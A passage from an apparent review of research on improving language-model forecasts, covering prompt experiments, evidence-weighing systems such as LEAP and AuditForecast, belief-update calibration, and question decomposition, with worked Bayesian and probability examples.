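The frequency prompt's gain is no longer significant after correction. The paper's results table lists its p-value as 0.128 before correction and 0.774 after. However, the estimate is 2.56 standard errors below zero, which corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of 0.0104, so the researchers seem to have corrected twice. Correcting once would give 0.128, which is still above 0.05.

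The main analysis is a mixed-effects model, which allows for some questions and some models producing larger differences than others whatever the prompt. A t-test treats all of the nearly 400 differences as unrelated. The mixed-effects model's standard errors are about the same as those of the t-tests, though one might expect them to be larger. Its estimates are all about 0.005 higher than the simple averages, which makes the apparent gains smaller and the apparent harms larger. Unanswered questions may be part of the reason, because the two methods give them different weight.

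The simple averages are also doubtful because all 37 comparisons use the same control answers. If the control happened to do badly on a few questions, every other prompt would look better. Of the 37 prompts, 25 had better average scores than the control. Just repeating the question before answering improved the average score by 0.011, and telling the model to take a deep breath improved it by 0.009. Compared with those two prompts, thinking about base rates has an advantage of only about 0.005 to 0.01.

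In both analyses, asking the model to reason step by step, with no mention of base rates, produced the same average gain as the base-rate prompt. Some of the base-rate prompt's benefit may therefore come from writing out any reasoning at all, which many newer models do without being told.

### Combined prompts and the conditional odds-ratio prompt

The second study tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Combining instructions did not produce the larger gain that would be expected if the first study's small gains were real and independent. The base-rate and frequency instructions together improved the score by 0.004, and adding step-by-step reasoning to the base-rate instruction left it unchanged. The largest improvement, 0.009, came from a prompt that combined base rates, frequencies, pros and cons, scenarios and a premortem,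 but it wasn't significant. Prompts written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools changed the score by 0.006 or less in either direction. Because it reused the same questions, the second study can't serve as an independent check on the first.

One prompt did clearly worse than the control in the main analysis, and human superforecasters had written it. It came from the paper that introduced ForecastBench, and it asks the model to do the following:

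1. Rephrase the question as a statement about the future.
2. Give the odds that the statement is true.
3. Think of two or three related statements that would make the original more or less likely if they were true, without settling it.
4. Give new odds for the original statement on the assumption that each related statement is true.
5. Consider all of these odds and give a final answer between 0 and 100.

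This prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023, or by 0.016 in the simple average. The smaller figure is not significant after correction, so the harm is less certain than that of the Bayesian prompt.

The steps leave out numbers that the final answer needs. If A is the original statement and B a related one, the rules of probability require:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

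The prompt asks only for the probability of A given B. Suppose A is an airline going bankrupt this year and B is the airline missing a debt payment. Bankruptcy might have a 40% probability after a missed payment and 1% otherwise. If a missed payment has a 5% probability, the overall probability of bankruptcy is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 3%. A model that has just written down 40% without estimating how likely a missed payment is could easily give too high a forecast. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, while the six models' averages across all prompts ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%. This is consistent with the prompt raising forecasts, though the researchers did not test for that effect.

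The mixed units may also have caused errors. Odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of 20%, but a model that reads them as a fraction will report 25%.

### Why did the instructions help so little?

Several explanations are plausible, and the published figures allow a partial check of some of them.

Forecasts were more extreme under the Bayesian prompt, averaging 19.9 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 under the control. Moving further from 50% worsens the average Brier score unless the forecaster also knows more. If a forecast lies a distance d from 0.5, its Brier score is 0.25 − d + d² when it is on the right side and 0.25 + d + d² when it is on the wrong side. The d² term worsens the score in both cases.

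Based on the means and standard deviations that Schoenegger and colleagues report, the average of d² is about 0.063 under the Bayesian prompt and 0.036 under the control. The difference of 0.027 nearly equals the average worsening of 0.025. The model's updates therefore made its forecasts more extreme without, on average, moving them closer to the outcomes.

More extreme forecasts don't always score worse, however. Step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts more extreme, at 17.2 points from 50%, but the average score improved. For propose-evaluate-select, the increase in d² explains only about half of the worsening in the score. The rest may come from selecting one of the five candidate answers, since averaging them all would have reduced the errors.

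The models had no access to news. The prompts contained only the question, and the models' knowledge ended between 5 and 14 months before the events. No instruction could tell them what had happened since. A model told to update on "more specific information" had to recall that information or make it up. The scores also suggest that the models had little to work with, because answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. In the second study, o1 scored 0.216 and GPT-4o 0.208.

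Each model chose its evidence, judged it and gave a final number in a single reply. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. We can infer little from these results about systems that weigh each piece of evidence in a separate call.

The study used too few questions to detect small improvements reliably. The standard error of each estimate was about 0.0055, so a real improvement of 0.01 would reach significance a little under half the time if the researchers had tested only one prompt, and less often after correcting for all 37. To detect it four times out of five in a single planned test, they would have needed roughly 240 questions. The study can rule out large gains from these prompts on these models, but not gains of 0.01.

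### Later models

Later experiments gave models news, and prompt wording still did not help much. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models summaries of up to 30 articles per question and compared two prompts. The direct prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster and should consider what could move the forecast up or down. The other asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event. The script was meant to elicit knowledge that a direct question might not.

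The script mostly made forecasts worse. The Brier score of o3, a reasoning model, rose from 0.135 with the direct prompt to 0.199 with the script, and GPT-4.1's rose from 0.154 to 0.184. Lu also found that asking for a range before the final probability worked slightly better, much as SHELF asks experts for the lowest and highest plausible values first. In the test of the 2024 models, a similar instruction improved the score by 0.006, which was not statistically significant.

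The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt. With the same direct prompt and the same news, GPT-4o scored 0.188, 0.053 worse than o3. In Schoenegger and colleagues' main analyses, none of the 55 alternative prompts improved scores by even a third of that difference.

Some researchers have had software search for a good prompt instead of writing one based on research about human forecasters. In June 2025, Wilson used an automatic prompt optimizer that improved GPT-4.1-nano's forecasts significantly and GPT-4.1's moderately, but did not improve those of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 also worked on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.

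Even the gain for GPT-4.1 did not last. Wilson had scored the prompts against the Metaculus community's forecasts rather than actual outcomes. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that when GPT-4.1 later forecast about 350 live questions, it scored 2.76 points per question with the optimized prompt and 4.71 with the ordinary one. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters prompts and keeps the best, also barely changed performance.

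The harm from Bayesian instructions has the best support in later work. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse in both of Metaculus's optimization studies. There were few such prompts, but the direction matches the result for the 2024 models. Telling a model to update like a Bayesian is evidently different from the model having the likelihoods and combining them correctly. The strongest models do the latter almost perfectly on problems that state all the numbers.

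The evidence for using base rates is weaker. *AI Forecasting in 2026* also describes a survey of people who built bots for a fall 2025 tournament, in which 40% of the top 15 said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half. This is a correlation among bots that differed in many other ways. Also, a bot that looks up how often something has happened is doing more than a model that answers from memory.

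Instructions to follow these habits may also help newer models less, because the models may already follow them unprompted. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), a model started from a base rate in 9% of its replies before it was trained on forecasting questions and in 50% afterward, although no prompt asked for one.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the most recent comparison and uses the strongest models, ranging from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. The models received the plans of economics experiments and forecast the results, with up to 1,459 questions from 36 papers. One alternative prompt asked for a structured reference class drawn from the relevant literature, a more demanding form of the base-rate habit. Another asked the model to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither prompt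 improved accuracy consistently across models.

These forecasts are of effect sizes rather than yes-or-no events, and the original prompt already asked for a full distribution. The test therefore shows that the extra step adds little to a detailed request, but it doesn't compare the step with a plain request. Vivalt found that experiments with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast, although the pattern varied by model and source. One possible explanation is that models benefit more from additional facts than from additional instructions, but longer plans may simply belong to more predictable experiments.

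Vivalt also ran the original prompt a second time, unchanged. Fable 5's mean squared error fell 8%, from 0.0323 to 0.0296, and GPT-5.1's rose 10%, from 0.0398 to 0.0437. A researcher who had changed the prompt between runs could easily have attributed these differences to the new wording, so a comparison of prompts needs repeated runs of both versions.

People who build forecasting bots have largely moved their effort away from writing good forecasters' habits into prompts. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, Metaculus's analysis of 48 bots from its spring 2026 tournament, advises builders to work on research features before reasoning features. In *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, which collects comments from 37 builders, the leading theme is that simple designs beat complex ones. Many of these builders had not run controlled comparisons, so their advice reflects experience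 more than evidence.

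## Does weighing each piece of evidence separately improve a forecast?

Weighing each piece of evidence separately produced better forecasts than letting the model read everything and give a probability in both systems built around the method, LEAP and AuditForecast. In a third comparison, it did clearly worse than an agent that revises a written summary after every search.

A model can be given all the evidence in one prompt and asked for a probability. Alternatively, it can rate each piece of evidence separately, judging only how strongly that piece suggests the event will or won't happen, and a formula then combines the ratings.

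### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 20% chance of passing this year, which is odds of 0.25. A newspaper then reports that a key senator supports it, a report three times as likely if the bill will pass as if it won't. The forecaster also learns that the legislative calendar is crowded, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. The new odds are 0.25 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the probability is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%.

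Suppose a website then copies the newspaper's report and the forecaster multiplies by 3 again. The odds rise to 1.8 and the probability to 64%, although nobody has learned anything new. The copy should have had a ratio of 1, because once the first report exists, a copy is just as probable whether or not the bill passes. Multiplying ratios that were judged in isolation is correct only if the items are conditionally independent, meaning that one item tells you nothing about the others if you already know whether the event happens.

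The right ratio also depends on how a source goes wrong. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) derives it for a source that names one answer out of several. If the source is right with probability r, the log of the ratio between its answer and a rival answer is:

ln(r/(1 − r)) − ln ν

Here ν is the probability that the source would name this particular answer, given that it is wrong and the rival is true. A source that is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over four answers gives a ratio of 4/0.25 = 16. If it names this same answer whenever it is wrong, the ratio is only 4.

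### LEAP: one call for each piece of evidence

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, describe a system that never asks the model for a forecast. An agent first searches the web, and up to six items go on to the following steps:

1. **Set a prior without the evidence.** If the quantity has a reliable history, as a share price does, software computes the prior from it. Otherwise, the model gives a base rate from background knowledge, or the options start out roughly equal.
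2. **Judge each item alone.** In each call, the model sees the question and one item, but no other evidence and no running total. It labels how the item bears on each possible answer and names the item's original source.
3. **Turn the labels into likelihoods.** A fixed table does this. On questions with several right answers, for example, strong support means that the item has a probability of 0.85 if the option is right and 0.15 if it is wrong, a ratio of 5.7.
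4. **Repeat the judgments.** The model judges each item ten times. If the labels disagree, software pulls the likelihoods toward neutral.
5. **Group items from a common source.** Only one item from each group counts.
6. **Combine.** A formula updates the prior with the remaining likelihoods, without another call to the model.
7. **Leave each item out in turn.** The change in the forecast is that item's contribution.

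One question was who would win the 2026 Rugby Europe Championship. A single reading of the evidence put Portugal first, at 33%, while LEAP gave 80% to Georgia, which won. Without the official tournament page, LEAP's probability for Georgia would have been 36 percentage points lower. A user can therefore identify and check the page that most affected the forecast, which is harder to do from a paragraph of reasoning.

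For a numerical quantity, the model extracts a value from each item, and software assigns it a standard deviation based on the item's type, age and source. The combined estimate is an average that weights each value by 1 divided by its squared standard deviation. For Apple's highest share price on January 23, 2026, the prior came from seven recent daily highs, with a mean of $250.74 and a standard deviation of $7.52. LEAP rejected an analyst's $190 target price because it was more than four standard deviations from the prior mean. The final estimate was $250.16, with a standard deviation of $5.70.

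The true high was $249.41. A single reading did better here, with an estimate of $249.00 and a narrower range that also contained the true value.

### LEAP against a single reading

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 347 tasks, giving both the same evidence. Only 157 of the tasks are forecasts. The rest are research and browsing questions with known answers, mostly rewritten as multiple choice.

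LEAP was more accurate than the single reading with all five models tested, by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points. Its Brier score was better with three of them, and improved most with Grok 4.20 Fast, from 0.297 to 0.192. The two methods had the same Brier score with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the single reading was slightly better with DeepSeek-V3.2, at 0.231 against 0.237. (The paper's Brier score averages over all the options of a question, so these figures are not comparable with those for yes-or-no forecasts.) LEAP also improved most scores when it was applied to evidence that four existing agent programs had collected, though accuracy with DeerFlow stayed at 35%.

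Chen and colleagues attribute the two weak Brier results to a difference in calibration. They argue that a single reading puts a high probability on one option, which scores well when that option is right. But they measured calibration with GPT-5.4-mini, for which LEAP had the better Brier score, so their explanation is untested for the two models with weak results.

The same GPT-5.4-mini runs on 60 of the tasks show which parts of LEAP matter. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the probability given to the top option and how often that option was right.

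| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single reading, given LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Average of two readings, given LEAP's prior | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated judgments | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The prior is essential, since LEAP without it did worse than a single reading. But giving the same prior to a single reading closed only slightly more than a quarter of the gap with full LEAP. Extra computation doesn't explain the rest. The average of two readings used slightly more text than full LEAP, and LEAP without repeated judgments used about as much as a single reading.

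On the forecasting questions in this subset, the Brier score fell from 0.284 to 0.214, so the gain does not come only from looking up known facts. However, 60 tasks is a small sample, and the published figures do not show how much the results would vary with a different set of 60.

### AuditForecast: a statistical model first

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuditForecast in the same month that LEAP appeared. AuditForecast puts more effort into the prior. The agent first chooses a quantitative model that suits the question, searches for the inputs that model needs, and computes a base probability. It then looks for factors the model leaves out. A scope check removes any that the base probability already includes, and an independence check merges those with the same underlying cause. Finally, the agent gives each remaining factor an odds multiplier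 and multiplies the base odds by all of them.

One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. They stood at $296.71 the night before. With daily movements of about 1.5% and no trend, the base probability was 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The agent added three factors:

- stock index futures had fallen overnight (0.85)
- the shares had repeatedly risen above $300 during the day and closed below it (0.78)
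- recent earnings were strong and the company was buying back shares (1.12)

The product is odds of 0.229, or a probability of 18.6%. The shares closed below $300. Three research agents that argued in prose had given probabilities of 43%, 45% and 75%.

Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on live questions from April and May 2026, using 831 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini and 709 for Gemini 3 Flash. They compared it with the same models searching and reasoning freely. AuditForecast had the better Brier score for every model on every platform. GPT-5.4's score improved from 0.134 to 0.123 on the prediction market Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on Kalshi, another prediction market. All three models beat Polymarket's prices, but Kalshi's prices beat GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Many questions concerned share prices over the same few weeks, so they provide less independent evidence than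 their number suggests.

AuditForecast changes both what the agent searches for and how it combines the results, so these gains cannot be attributed to the multiplication alone. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a price would cross a threshold, the base probability scored 0.098 by itself and 0.094 with the factors, compared with 0.124 for two specialized time-series models.

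A smaller test, on 37 Polymarket events, comes closer to isolating the effect of the arithmetic. The agent scored 0.076 when it multiplied its factors and 0.082 when it weighed them in prose (lower is better). The base probability alone scored 0.080, so weighing the factors in prose was slightly worse than leaving them out. With so few events, any of these differences could be due to chance.

### A written belief state against explicit likelihoods

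Despite its name, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster doesn't use Bayes' rule. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes it as an agent that takes up to ten steps, most of them searches. At each step, it writes a belief state with a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. The model revises this text by judgment and then chooses what to look up next.

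Murphy used 400 questions from ForecastBench to compare the agent with a version that kept its search results but wrote no belief state. Scores are on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The belief state raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 70.3 to 72.2. GPT-5.4 scored 71.2 without it and 70.8 with it. With the belief state, repeated forecasts of the same market question became much more alike for the two Gemini models but not for GPT-5.4, which may help explain the difference.

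Murphy then replayed the evidence from 80 of the questions and replaced the written revisions with explicit updates. For each search step, Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical the new evidence would be, from 0 to 10, in two separate prompts, first assuming that the event happens and then assuming that it doesn't. Ratings of 8 and 4 give a likelihood ratio of (8 + 0.5)/(4 + 0.5), or 1.9. The 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite ratio. Because the steps overlap, Murphy also multiplied every log ratio by a weight, α, and reported the value that worked best. With a weight of 0.35, a ratio of 1.9 becomes 1.25.

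The table converts Murphy's results to ordinary Brier scores.

| How the forecast is updated | Best weight α | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Written belief state | – | 0.088 |
| No update from the starting point (market price or 50%) | – | 0.136 |
| Ratings of each step's full text, judged alone | 0.05 | 0.136 |
| Ratings of the full text, given a summary of earlier evidence | 0.35 | 0.123 |
| Ratings of a short summary, given all earlier summaries and the belief state's evidence | 0.35 | 0.117 |

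Rating each step in isolation barely improved the forecast. Ratings helped when the model knew what the agent had already found, but even the best version achieved only about two-fifths of the written belief state's improvement over no update. Murphy chose α on the same 80 questions used for scoring, which gave the ratings an advantage. The belief state also had an advantage, because it had guided the searches that produced the evidence.

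A typicality rating is also a poor substitute for a likelihood. Suppose a news item has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the event happens and 1 in 100,000 if it doesn't. The true ratio is 100, but a model might rate the item 0 both times because it is so unusual in either case, which gives a ratio of 1. Murphy found that asking for the log ratio directly produced answers that were inflated, often had the wrong sign, and always led to worse forecasts.

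Written revision can also do something that multiplying ratios cannot. In one trial, the agent had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Its probability fell to 5% after the first search, rose to 65% when it learned of the executive order renaming the gulf, and stayed there for several steps. It then dropped to 28% at submission, without a new search result, because the agent realized that the site's static maps would take a long time to update. The site did not make the change in time. Bayes' rule has no step for noticing what old evidence implies. (Four other trials missed the point, and the average forecast was 57%.)

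These results contradict LEAP's less directly than it may seem, because the two tests used different comparison models and different kinds of evidence. LEAP beat a model that read the evidence once, while Murphy's ratings did worse than a model that reconsidered the evidence at every step. LEAP's items were single passages with simple labels, whereas Murphy's steps averaged about 7,600 characters of search results each. No published test has compared LEAP's labels with a written belief state on the same evidence.

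### Do models move too much or too little?

If models consistently overreacted or underreacted to evidence, software could correct for it. The measurements so far don't agree on a direction.

Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, asked models for probabilities over the possible answers to 4,975 science, mathematics and general reasoning questions. They then showed the models outside evidence, such as another system's scores for the answers, and asked again. They fitted this equation:

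ln(new probability) = α × [ln(old probability) + ln(evidence score)] + c

A Bayesian who treated the scores as likelihoods would have a slope α of 1. This α is fitted to the model's behavior, unlike the weight that Murphy chose. The pooled estimate was 1.16, which looks like a slight overreaction, but the median slopes for particular prompts were between 0.54 and 0.84. On 30 questions, GPT-5.2 had a median slope of 1.06 when calculated from stated probabilities and 0.80 when calculated from token probabilities. The result also depends on how the researchers scaled the scores, which are not true likelihoods.

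A slope above 1 doesn't always mean that the model moved too far, because α multiplies the old probability too. If one of two possible answers starts at 20% and the evidence favors it 3 to 1, Bayes' rule gives odds of 0.75, or 42.9%. A slope of 1.16 gives 41.7%, a smaller move than under Bayes' rule, and a slope of 0.54 gives 46.1%, a larger one. High slopes make the final probabilities more extreme, whichever way the evidence points. That may be why prompts with higher slopes had worse calibration in Farmer and colleagues' data, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

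*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by giving the starting belief and the evidence separate terms. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model updated its beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, though larger models were more consistent with the rule. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models generally became more confident in the correct outcome of an experiment as they saw more evidence, up to 16 pieces. But on DepMap, a dataset about the genes that cancer cells depend on, the beliefs of two leading models hardly shifted on average.

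The audit of AuditForecast's factors suggests the opposite. On stock questions, a judge model found that 73% of GPT-5.4's factors had the right direction and 66% had a suitable size, with many more overstated factors than understated ones. But the judge knew how the price had moved. A sensible multiplier of 0.8 can look wrong after the shares rise, so some of these apparent errors may be bad luck.

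Most of these measurements do not involve forecasts, and none supports a general correction. A developer would have to estimate a correction for their own model and prompt, using questions with known outcomes.

### When the evidence is not independent

The main objection to weighing each piece of evidence separately is that it can double-count information. News coverage often repeats the same information, and a model that sees only one item at a time cannot detect the repetition.

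LEAP's grouping handles the simplest cases. It reduced the average number of evidence items per task from 5.1 to 4.4, and without it calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.158. Grouping all items from the same website instead lowered calibration error to 0.080 but worsened the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.214, presumably because it discarded some useful items.

The grouping relies on the source names the model writes. Software matches two names if they contain the same main words, even in a different order, but not if the words differ. The grouping also misses items that have different sources but a common cause. For example, a fall in stock index futures and a fall in Apple's shares may both follow from the same news about oil prices.

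The grouping also doesn't compare the items with the prior. In LEAP's Apple forecast, one item was the previous day's high of $250.74, which was probably already included in the seven-day price history and was identical to the prior's mean. Counting it again hardly moved the estimate but reduced the standard deviation from about $6.40 to $5.70, so the forecast was probably too confident.

AuditForecast's scope check is designed to catch this mistake, and its independence check covers common causes. Removing either check worsened the Brier score on the 37 events from 0.076 to about 0.082. But the same agent proposes and checks the factors, so if it misses an overlap the first time, it may well miss it again.

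A blunter remedy is to shrink every ratio, as Murphy did. This limits the effect of repeated evidence but also weakens new evidence. LEAP did best with its likelihoods at full strength rather than half or double, perhaps because it had already removed duplicates and discounted items that agree.

Judging each item in isolation can make a forecast worse even when no item repeats another. For example, news that shareholders approved a merger matters much less if a regulator has already blocked the deal. Murphy's ratings improved when the model knew the earlier evidence, which suggests that such context matters. If the model saw a summary of earlier items but not the running probability, it could discount both repeated and outdated news. However, each judgment would then depend on the order of the items, which would make LEAP's contributions harder to interpret.

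### Why did an instruction to reason like a Bayesian not have the same effect?

The results differ partly because LEAP and AuditForecast had real evidence, while the 2024 models that did worse with the Bayesian prompt had no news to update on.

LEAP also guards against the overly extreme forecasts that the Bayesian prompt produced. The model chooses a label rather than a number, most labels have a modest fixed strength, and disagreement between repeated judgments reduces that strength further. If no usable evidence remains, the forecast stays at the prior. On a question about when a piece of writing was published, LEAP retained no evidence and gave each of four dates 25%, while a single reading gave 63% to a wrong date.

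The word "Bayesian" probably did not cause the harm. AuditForecast's prompt also calls for "a structured Bayesian approach", and its forecasts improved. But it also requires the agent to compute a base probability where possible, give evidence for every factor, and use code for the arithmetic.

Murphy's explicit updates followed the formula exactly but still did much worse than a model revising its own notes, because the ratings that went into the formula carried so little information.

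## Does breaking a question into parts improve the answer?

Breaking a question into parts and combining the answers with a formula has rarely made a model's final answer more accurate. One forecasting system did slightly better when it researched subquestions separately, but it also did more research when it used them. The SRI interviewer splits up a quantity only if the expert would find the parts easier to judge, and for models, the parts are often about as hard to judge as the whole.

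### The law of total probability

The conditional odds-ratio prompt left out some of the numbers that the law of total probability requires. For an event X and a fact z that affects it, the law is:

P(X) = P(z) × P(X given z) + P(not z) × P(X given not z)

For example, a factory may have a 30% chance of losing its main customer this year. It has an 80% chance of closing if it loses the customer and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Combining these gives a probability of closing of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

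A model is incoherent if it gives those three probabilities, which imply 38%, but answers 50% when asked directly. On the log-odds scale, the two answers are −0.49 and 0, a gap of 0.49. At least one of the four probabilities must be wrong, but the gap doesn't show which.

### When the parts help

Errors in the parts carry over into the combined answer. In the factory example, a 10-point error in the chance of losing the customer moves the result by 6 points, because the factory is 60 points more likely to close if the customer leaves. A 10-point error in the 80% chance of closing if the customer leaves moves the result by 3 points, and the same error in the 20% chance of closing if the customer stays moves it by 7.

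If a model is typically off by 10 points on each part, and the errors are independent, the combined answer is typically off by √(6² + 3² + 7²) = 9.7 points, which is hardly better than a direct answer that is off by 10. Halving the errors in the parts would halve the combined error to 4.8 points. But if all three parts are 10 points too high, they imply 54%, which is 16 points too high. Decomposition therefore helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it can make the answer worse when the same mistake affects every part.

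### Do a model's parts agree with its direct answers?

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured the gap between direct and combined answers in seven models. The idea came from Scientist AI, a system proposed by the research organization LawZero that could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations. Its training would penalize disagreement between the two answers. Potash wanted to know whether the two answers already agree in models trained without this penalty.

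In each test item, the model has to infer z from records in the prompt. There are four families of items:

- **Source:** up to three sources with known track records report on a claim, and z is whether one of them is careful or careless.
- **Diagnostic:** an inspection log describes a faulty machine, and z is which of three faults it has.
- **Causal:** a table counts outcomes under two treatments, and z is a factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.
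- **HoVer:** a claim from the fact-checking dataset HoVer, with invented names, consists of several linked sub-claims. Here z is either the truth of the linking sub-claim or the reliability of a source.

All items except the causal ones come in two versions, one that states every probability and one that uses words such as "usually". Potash generated the items from known numbers, so each has a correct answer.

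One source item asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. A newspaper, the Gazette, reports that it won't. Given the track records, the probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closing is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these five probabilities in a separate call, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

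A gap can arise because the model's answers change with the wording of the question. To measure this, Potash asked some items in three wordings. Gaps of +0.4, 0 and −0.4 on the same item average zero, so they are rewording noise. Gaps of +0.3, +0.4 and +0.5 point to an inconsistency that persists. An average over three wordings still contains some noise, which the formula for the persistent part removes:

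persistent gap = √(mean of the squared average gaps − noise variance/3)

| Model | Mean gap (log-odds) | Mean gap (percentage points) | Persistent gap | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
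| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap in log-odds, but most of GLM's is noise, so averaging repeated answers should reduce it more than Gemini's. DeepSeek's two answers agree almost exactly on most items and differ widely on a few. Its persistent gap exceeds its mean gap because squaring gives more weight to those few large differences.

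No fixed correction would remove the persistent gaps, since they vary from item to item. On average, Haiku's direct answers were higher than its combined answers, and Gemini's were lower. On HoVer items, where X is true only if several sub-claims are true, Haiku's pattern resembles the conjunction fallacy, but Gemini's is the reverse.

The gaps were close to zero on source and diagnostic items that stated every number. They were largest on HoVer items in words, at 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. On diagnostic items in words, the same models had gaps of only 0.11 and 0.08, so translating words into numbers was not the main difficulty. The larger HoVer gaps probably came from having to link several uncertain claims.

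Longer reasoning did not predict smaller gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900 and came third. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a single model. Wordings that led to more reasoning produced neither larger nor smaller gaps.

### Which answer is nearer the truth?

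Across all items, the combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct one only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. It lowered the average error for just three models (Gemini, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok), and by at most 0.07. The average errors for all seven models together show why, with everything in log-odds:

| Probability | Error on items with numbers | Error on items in words |
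|---|---|---|
| z | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| X given z | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| X, asked directly | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| X, combined from the parts | 0.11 | 0.72 |

When questions used words like "usually" instead of numbers, the parts were almost as hard to answer as the whole question, and combining them did not improve the answer. Some of the error on these questions is unavoidable because the correct answer depends on the exact number the word stands for.

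When the two answers differed by more than 0.5, the better one depended on the model:

| Model | Cases | Error of direct answer | Error of combined answer | Combined answer closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

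The combined answer was usually better for Gemini (16 of 25 cases, or 64%). The direct answer was usually better for Haiku and DeepSeek, where the combined answer was better in only 9 of 32 cases and 6 of 16 (38%), respectively. These samples are small, and the Gemini and DeepSeek results could easily be chance, though Haiku's is less likely to be. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus had too few large gaps to compare. DeepSeek had more trouble judging z, with an average error of 1.06, than judging the probabilities of X given z, where its average error was 0.63.

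A large gap is still a useful warning, even if it doesn't show which answer to trust. In every model, direct answers with gaps above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with gaps of at most 0.1. Part of this is arithmetic, since a gap of 0.5 means that at least one answer is off by 0.25 or more. A small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy. Even when the gap was at most 0.1, direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, because both routes can lead to the same mistake. (Other researchers measure incoherence by how much a bettor could profit from it.)

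Decomposition worked as intended on one causal item. A table described 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, and the question was what percentage would keep most of their capacity if all were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the rate among batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. That rate is too high because technicians had used slow charging mostly on the older line, whose slowly charged batteries lasted longer. When asked about each part separately, DeepSeek got every part right, and the parts imply the correct answer of 60.5%. Each part took only a simple calculation from the table, but answering the whole question directly required noticing that the slowly charged batteries were not representative of all 300.

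### Networks with many parts

A Bayesian network extends the law of total probability to many variables. It consists of a diagram, whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Software can use these to compute the probability of any event in the network. The tables grow quickly as a variable depends on more others. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three other yes-or-no variables needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of their values.

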